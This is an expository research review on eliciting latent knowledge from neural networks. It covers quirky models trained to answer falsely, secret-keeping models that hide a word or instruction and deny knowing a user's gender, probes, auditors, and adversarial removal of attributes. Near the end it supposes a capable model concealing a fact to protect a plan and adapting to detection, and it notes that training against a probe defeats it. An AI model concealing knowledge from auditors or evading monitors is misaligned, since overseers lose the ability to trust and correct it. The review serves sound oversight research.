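Researchers have already run tests with some of these conditions on language models. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned (further trained) existing models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name is "Bob". They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions and fine-tuned eight models of up to 12 billion parameters on each set separately, which gave 96 quirky models.

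Bob's mistakes follow a different rule in each set. In the addition set, he accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so the model learns to call "25 + 14 = 49" false for Alice and true for Bob. In a set about cities, he puts a city in the Northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. A quirky model therefore gives predictable false answers to questions it has never seen, unlike the image classifiers trained on random wrong labels.

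### Training on Alice, testing on Bob

Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts. The model's answers match the correct answers on those prompts, so a probe could learn to track either one. The two differ on Bob's prompts, where a probe that tracks the correct answer behaves like a direct translator and a probe that tracks the model's answer repeats Bob's mistakes. In the hardest test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

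They also chose the layer without using Bob's questions. They picked the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as on the best layer, tested on prompts like its training prompts. The layer matters because probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when the name changed to Bob, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead.

The best probe recovered 89% of a gap in AUROC, which here measures how well a probe ranks true statements above false ones. The gap has two ends:

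- The floor is the AUROC, measured against the truth, of a probe trained on Bob's false labels in Bob's prompts. It stands in for the model's untruthful answers.
- The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. It stands in for the model's truthful answers.

The 89% is therefore a share of the distance between untruthful and truthful performance, not an accuracy. It comes from a test that switched between the two names without also moving to harder questions. In the hardest test the share was 75%, with a floor of 0.53, a ceiling of 0.87 and a probe AUROC of 0.79. At that AUROC, the probe still put about one in five pairs of statements in the wrong order.

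The results behind the average also varied widely by subject. In the hardest test, the same method recovered 92% of the gap on hemisphere questions but only 40% on science questions. The models had hardly learned Bob's mistakes on the capitals and authors question sets, so the gap there was almost zero and the share recovered meant little.

CCS, which looks for opposite scores on a claim and its negation, recovered 54% when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from questions with both names and at every level of difficulty. Such a method was used because it can learn from unlabelled questions, but doing so made the results worse here, as one would expect from the 2026 study of unsupervised elicitation.

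Probes could certainly read the truth from the models' activations. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's prompts had an AUROC of 0.862 on the final layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. However, fine-tuning had rewarded each model for working out the right answer whenever Alice's name appeared. In the addition questions, the name comes after the sum, so the model has processed the sum before the name can affect its activations. A model that never has to answer truthfully in any context might retain less information about the right answers.

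Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model's answers can't be trusted, a problem the experiments on wrong labels had left open. They recorded the outputs of probes on every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the probes' outputs were for a new question. With the best probes, this method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, although the detector was fitted without any untruthful examples.

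### A secret word, a secret instruction and the user's gender

Bob's models give false answers, but they were not trained to conceal anything. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models to play a game based on Taboo. Each model gives hints about its own secret word but never states it. The training conversations contain hints but not the word itself, so the model has to infer it.

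The comparison covers methods that use only the model's text and two that read its activations. The logit lens applies the model's final output map to activations from an earlier layer, to find which words those activations already make likely. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into a small number of active features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. The figures are percentages.

| Method | Models whose word came up in ten attempts | Correct attempts |
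|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5 | 2.4 |
| Starting the model's answer for it, after three turns of play | 70 | 57.5 |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95 | 54.5 |
| Logit lens, best guess | 35 | 16.5 |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75 | 35 |
| Sparse autoencoder, best guess | 35 | 12 |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55 | 35 |

The models never stated the secret word, but their hints alone were enough to identify it for 19 of the 20 models. This test therefore doesn't show that finding the secret requires access to the activations.

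*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) later added two other secrets. One model receives an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, and follows it without revealing it. Another gives advice suited to a user of one gender, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

A smaller language model, the auditor, guessed the secret. It was given the kind of secret to look for, a reply from the secret-keeper, and whatever a method had extracted. For the word and the gender, the auditor made one guess and was scored on accuracy, so random guessing would score 50% on gender. For the instruction, it made five guesses, GPT-4 rated how close each was to the real instruction, and the best rating counted.

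Two text-only methods worked best when the prompts asked for the secret outright. In one, the model completes a reply that has been started for it, such as "My secret is:". In the other, the model writes the user's next message, where its training in secrecy may not apply. With either method, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the instruction and the gender. Every method mostly failed on the secret word, though asking for it in another language helped.

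The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped the auditor, but less. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, and its activations may then contain little trace of the secret. As a control, they applied the same tools to the models before fine-tuning, which serves the same purpose as an untrained baseline. The results didn't help the auditor, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could partly decode.

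### Gaps that nobody trained in

Language models can also fail to express information they encode, even when they haven't been trained to conceal it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured such gaps for about 1,700 factual questions on subjects such as authors and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer if it was missing, and calculated the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. They calculated some scores from the model's output probabilities and one from a linear probe on its hidden states.

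Averaged over three models, the probe's share of correctly ordered answer pairs was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's candidate answers included two correct ones and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by Gemma's probability of generating them ordered three pairs correctly. Asking Gemma whether each answer was true ordered five correctly, and the probe ordered all eight correctly.

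Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in its 1,000 attempts. In 7.2% of questions on average, the models generated no correct answer and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to pick from the sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%, but it reached 32.0% when they added the missing correct answers to the samples.

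Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a larger gap on a simpler task. They asked models to compare a number in ordinary notation with one in scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². In seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, linear probes identified the larger number with 93.5% to 98.9% accuracy. When asked, the same models were right only 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

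Part of this gap is unrelated to numbers. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, apparently because the answer came second in the prompt's one worked example. More examples improved every model's answers. The probes had also learned from 8,000 labelled pairs, while the models had seen a single example. After Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same training pairs, the models' average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 91.6%. The probes averaged about 96.4%, so the gap shrank from 39 percentage points to about five.

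The probe in *Inside-Out* had a similar advantage because it was trained on labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions, while the output-based scores had no such training. Both studies show that correct answers are easier to read from the hidden states than from the outputs, but not how much of that difference would remain if the output-based scores were trained as carefully as the probe.

### Unable to say, and does not say

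A merged-label classifier cannot answer "dog" because it has no output for dogs. The language models in the tests above had the vocabulary for every correct answer, from the secret word to the larger number, but failed to give it for different reasons. The quirky models had learned to give a different answer, the secret-keepers had learned to withhold it, and the number models mostly needed better examples or more training. "Volvo Buses" is a borderline case because the model has the words for the answer but almost never puts them together.

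Language models give an experimenter more ways to get an answer than image classifiers do. A person can reword a question, write the start of the model's reply, show it examples or fine-tune it, all without access to activations. A method that reads activations should therefore have to outperform these methods. *Pando* (2026) tests this with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a behaviour they want to study. When the models explained their own decisions faithfully, prompting did at least as well as every method that used internal access. Internal access helped only when a method isolated the features behind a decision.

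*AuditBench* (2026) reached a similar result with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. Text-only tools with some supporting structure performed best overall. However, the choice of test model can affect this comparison. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical use and found that text-only audits succeeded more often on models that stated their bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. A testbed made up of such models will therefore make text-only audits look more effective than they would on other models.

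A language model can answer questions as a human simulator would, so being able to ask it what it knows does not solve ELK. A fluent reply could report either the model's own conclusion or the one a human would usually reach. Although language models are closer to the systems that worry people, a merged-label classifier is more like the SmartVault's predictor in that neither has a built-in way to answer questions.

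### Traces of narrow training

Training a language model to keep a secret can make the secret unrealistically easy to find, although language models look like a more realistic testbed than image classifiers. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics with other researchers' methods, including six Taboo models. They ran 10,000 ordinary texts through each model and its original version, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations on the first five word fragments of each text.

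The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference corresponded to words such as "culinary". Adding the difference to the model's activations during text generation made the model produce text like its fine-tuning data.

Minder and colleagues then gave these clues to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send each model five prompts. The agent identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the clues did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. Prompting alone worked very well on the Taboo models, however, because they openly admit to playing the game.

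The likely cause is that every training example has the same subject. A model can lower its loss by favouring that subject whatever the prompt. When Minder and colleagues cancelled this bias, loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested, and loss on ordinary text fell in two of them. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, although some models then learned the planted facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

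The same problem affected the work on secrets. In an earlier draft of the study with three kinds of secret, the Taboo models were trained without unrelated chat data, and Cywiński and colleagues later concluded that this made the activation-based methods unrealistically effective. The published version used ten times as much unrelated data as secret-related data. The models in the first Taboo paper were trained only on the game, so that paper's logit-lens figures may also be too high.

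A test model's realism depends on more than adding unrelated data. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Tools for reading activations still did far better on some models than on others, and how the training methods ranked on readability depended on the habit, the tool and the architecture. Models that learned the habit as part of a normal stage of training were often harder to read, and models that learned it by distillation were usually harder still.

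A high score on such a model therefore reflects the training recipe as well as the elicitation method. Results on merged-label classifiers also depend on the recipe, as the difference between ResNet and VGG showed, but no one deliberately trains these classifiers to represent the subclasses. If the network separates dogs from aeroplanes, it does so while learning to predict the merged labels.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) also studies models that often answer falsely, but safety researchers did not train this behavior into them. The models come from Chinese developers and give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. They sometimes answer the same questions correctly, which is evidence that they have the knowledge. On 90 questions, the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers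 were removing the chat format, showing the model truthful answers to other questions, and fine-tuning it to be honest about unrelated topics. No method eliminated the false answers.

Asking a model to judge its own replies detected falsehoods almost as well as using an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements came close and used fewer resources. These models are more realistic than CIFAR-10 classifiers, but their answer key consists of more than 1,500 facts supplied by another language model, whereas CIFAR-10 comes with its labels. Casademunt and colleagues also favoured questions that the models sometimes answer truthfully, so their results may not apply to knowledge that never appears in the outputs.

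## Image networks trained to remove a distinction

The secret-keeping language models learned not to state a word, but their training did not penalise activations that revealed it. The other experiments described so far also lacked this adversarial pressure. Fairness and privacy researchers apply it when, for example, they want a network to recognise the objects in a photograph without its representation revealing the gender of the people shown.

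### Penalising a readable attribute

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, attached a second network, the adversary, to a hidden layer of an image classifier. The adversary learns to predict gender from the activations by reducing its own loss, L_adv. The classifier minimises

L = L_task - λL_adv,

so its loss falls when the adversary does worse. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding gender and less on recognising objects. The adversary keeps training as the classifier changes, so that the penalty reflects what is readable at that moment.

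Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used the same method on tweets. They placed a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder, which produces the representation, and the adversary. The layer passes activations to the adversary unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by -λ. A single training step can then improve the adversary while moving the encoder in the direction that makes the adversary worse.

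An encoder can defeat its current adversary without removing any information. Suppose one hidden coordinate is 1 for men and -1 for women. If the encoder swaps the signs, an adversary that has learned the old rule will be wrong every time, but gender is as readable as before. The adversary then learns the new rule, and the encoder can swap back. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) found similar cycles in a toy version where each network has a single weight. Roy and Boddeti instead trained the encoder to make the adversary uncertain, by maximising the entropy of its predictions, and the toy version then converged.

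*Towards Privacy-Preserving Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2018) suggests two other remedies. One is to restart the adversary from random weights during training. The other is to train against several adversaries and, at each step, penalise the most confident one.

### What a fresh classifier recovers

Elazar and Goldberg showed that the adversary's accuracy is a poor measure of success. In one test it fell to 49.0%, about the same as guessing. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data, and it reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%.

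Song and Shmatikov (2019) ran the same kind of check on image networks in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. The table combines their image results with those of Elazar and Goldberg and those of Wang and colleagues, who used photographs from COCO and imSitu. All figures are percentages. The task scores are F1 scores for COCO and imSitu and accuracies for the rest. F1 combines the share of the network's labels that are correct with the share of the true labels that it finds.

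| Task | Attribute | Guessing | Read before removal | Read after removal | Task before | Task after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (COCO) | Gender | 50.0 | 70.5 | 64.9 | 53.8 | 52.5 |
| Actions (imSitu) | Gender | 50.0 | 76.9 | 62.7 | 40.1 | 37.9 |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 91.4 | 90.8 |
| Gender of a face (FaceScrub) | Identity | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 98.8 | 97.9 |
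| Gender of a face (UTKFace) | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| Sentiment of a tweet | Race | 50.0 | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Whether a tweet mentions a user | Race | 50.0 | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Whether a tweet mentions a user | Gender | 50.0 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Whether a tweet mentions a user | Age | 50.0 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

The fresh classifier beat guessing in every case. Removal lowered accuracy on the task by at most three points, but its effect on the attribute varied widely. It eliminated about 62% of the accuracy above guessing for scene type, but only about 11% for face identity. The scene network is in effect a merged-label classifier, since "indoor" covers bedrooms, kitchens and many other kinds of room.

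Stronger penalties did not reliably help. When Song and Shmatikov raised the weight on the adversary's loss, the FaceScrub network became worse at its task, while identity remained about as easy to read. On UTKFace, race became easier to read. Elazar and Goldberg used five adversaries at once to reduce recovery of race from the sentiment network to 54.8%, but with ten they could not train the network on its main task.

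In the COCO experiment, Wang and colleagues' fresh classifier read the network's logits, so the hidden layer may have retained more information about gender. But the objects in a photograph are also a clue to gender. A classifier given only the true object labels, with enough random errors to match the network's F1 score, predicted gender with about 60% accuracy. Removal therefore reduced the accuracy above what object labels alone provide from 9.9 percentage points to 4.6.

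### Removal applied to merged labels

Roy and Boddeti also removed subclass information from merged-label classifiers. They trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 standard merged labels of CIFAR-100 while penalising an adversary's ability to predict the 100 original classes. They then froze the encoder and trained a new two-layer classifier. They repeated the experiments five times and kept the best trade-offs, some of which appear below as percentages. The last column is the merged-label accuracy divided by five, which is the score expected from predicting the merged label and guessing among its five subclasses.

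| Training | Merged-label accuracy | Subclass accuracy | Guessing within the predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 72.0 | 30.7 | 14.4 |
| Raising the adversary's loss | 71.3 | 15.4 | 14.3 |
| Raising the adversary's entropy | 71.2 | 16.9 | 14.2 |
| Raising the adversary's entropy | 67.6 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| Raising the adversary's entropy | 59.1 | 2.8 | 11.8 |

Raising the adversary's loss reduced accuracy on the merged labels by less than one point and brought subclass accuracy close to guessing. However, subclass accuracy was already low before removal, at 30.7%. Touvron and colleagues recovered the same subclasses with 71.8% accuracy from a ResNet-50 trained on the same merged labels, so Roy and Boddeti started with either a poorer representation or a poorer method of reading subclasses from it.

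The last row shows that a classifier can miss information that a representation contains. The network's own two-layer predictor predicted the merged label from this representation with 59.1% accuracy. A fresh classifier could copy that predictor, assign each of its 20 scores to the five subclasses under that label, and pick one of the five. It would be right about 11.8% of the time, but the fresh classifier that was actually trained scored 2.8%. Its low score therefore reflects a failure of training as well as any loss of information about the subclasses.

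Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, got a better trade-off by concentrating the penalty on subclasses that resemble each other. They report 82% accuracy on the merged labels and 16% on the subclasses, which is almost exactly what guessing at random among the predicted label's subclasses would give. They acknowledge that testing subclass accuracy cannot guarantee privacy against every unseen classifier.

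### How to read a failed probe

The best possible accuracy at reading a subclass s from activations h is the average of max_s P(s | h) over all images. A probe's expected accuracy on new images is a lower bound on this value, so a probe's failure doesn't show that the subclass is unreadable. For example, a linear probe may fail completely to read the XOR of two bits even when the activations fully determine it.

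Song and Shmatikov recovered more from their image networks by converting the activations before classifying them. They trained a second network to recognise the attribute, then trained a small converter to turn the original network's activations into the second network's. A classifier that used the converter identified the type of scene with 19.7% accuracy, up from 12.6%, and race with 59.4%, up from 53.3%. On test images, the converter received only the original network's activations, so those activations must have contained the information behind the improvement.

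Newer removal methods are designed to resist more than one type of classifier. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that earlier methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear classifiers. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested three further types of classifier on short biographies after removing gender from their representations. The classifiers predicted gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always choosing the more common gender, and still predicted profession with at least 73.3% accuracy. When several types of classifier fail to recover a distinction, that is much better evidence of removal than one failed linear probe.

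A probe can also fail because the information is elsewhere in the network. Klein and Nabi's encoder produces two vectors, one for the task and one that absorbs private information and is meant to be discarded after training. In tests on celebrity faces, a classifier identified the person from the task vector with 75.1% accuracy before they added the adversary and less than 1% afterwards. Someone who probed only the task vector might conclude that the network did not encode identity, although training had encouraged it to encode identity in the other vector.

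Earlier layers may retain the information too. Song and Shmatikov trained a FaceScrub network with a penalty for making identity readable from its last hidden layer, then used its third convolutional layer as the starting point for an identity classifier. This classifier was 5.6 points more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same small data set. An equally strong penalty on the first convolutional layer prevented such gains but lowered the network's accuracy on gender by 45 points.

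Whether training removes a distinction also depends on what the adversary measures. *TrustCLIP* (2026) trained a representation to make photographs harder to reconstruct from it. The share of reconstructions with a detectable face fell from 70.2% to 19.8%, but a linear probe's accuracy on hair colour fell only from 91.4% to 89.9%. Training can also affect information beyond its target. In *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a penalty meant to make image-compression settings harder to read had the same effect on other information about how a photograph was produced.

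An attribute may still affect a network's decisions even if a linear probe can barely detect it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) points out that the attribute's effects may be nonlinear, spread across other units or already part of later computation. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that, even under favourable conditions, probes often rely partly on features that merely accompany the attribute. Removing those features may therefore lower a probe's accuracy without removing the attribute.

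### Indifference, removal and concealment

Merged-label training doesn't reward the network for reporting the subclasses or penalise it for representing them, and the neural collapse that draws them together is usually incomplete. Even penalising an output can leave much of the representation intact. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compared methods for making a CIFAR-10 classifier forget a class. Four of them reduced its output accuracy on that class to 0%, but linear probes still identified the class with 46% to 83% accuracy. The 46% was close to the result for a network retrained without the class, so a probe's success doesn't always mean that the network has retained what it learned about the class.

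Removal training penalises a network for any information about the attribute that a particular adversary can extract. The network may then discard the attribute, if the task doesn't need it, or encode it in a form that the adversary can't extract.

A capable model might hide a fact for its own reasons, such as to protect a plan that people would stop if they knew about it. It would need to keep the fact in order to act on it, so there would still be something to find, but it might also adapt to the methods people use to look for it. The networks that researchers trained on faces, scenes and tweets had no such reason to hide the attribute they were supposed to lose, and they usually did not need it.

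Finding subclasses when training doesn't penalise the distinction between them is weak evidence that a method can find a concealed fact, because the differences the merged-label experiment relies on can be very easy to remove. In the two-coordinate example, moving the aeroplanes and dogs to the same point would defeat every probe on that layer without hurting performance on the task. Ordinary training does little to encourage this, but even a small penalty on how readable the subclasses are would encourage it. However, a method that fails without such a penalty is unlikely to succeed with one.

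An image experiment could come closer to concealment by penalising a distinction that the task requires. In the invented example with coloured symbols, the network must compute whether two symbols match to assign the merged label. An adversary on the last layer could make the match hard to read there, but the network would still have to compute it, or something equivalent, in an earlier layer. The experimenter could then test whether an elicitation method finds the match, using a type of probe not used in training. The experiment would still not test a model's ability to anticipate the test.

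A defender of merged-label classifiers can reply that concealment may be the exception. Large models contain many facts that nobody has asked them to report, and many of these may go unreported because training rewards neither reporting nor hiding them. Gemma's difficulty with "Volvo Buses" shows no sign of concealment. Similarly, the SmartVault predictor's training rewards accurate video whether or not a person can read its record of the diamond.

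Song and Shmatikov's results give this reply some support. They trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, so race could not have helped with the task. A second classifier, trained on their representations, still identified race among four groups with 61% to 62% accuracy, about the same as when the training faces included several races. The result is less convincing without an untrained baseline, because skin colour may be readable from a network with random weights, as colour was in Hermann and Lampinen's networks.

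A merged-label classifier has the right incentives for facts of this kind, but it is unclear what share of the important facts they make up. The incentives can also change. If developers train a model to produce activations that a probe classifies as safe, they penalise whatever the probe can detect. The probe's earlier success, when training neither rewarded nor penalised what it could detect, is then no longer good evidence that it works.
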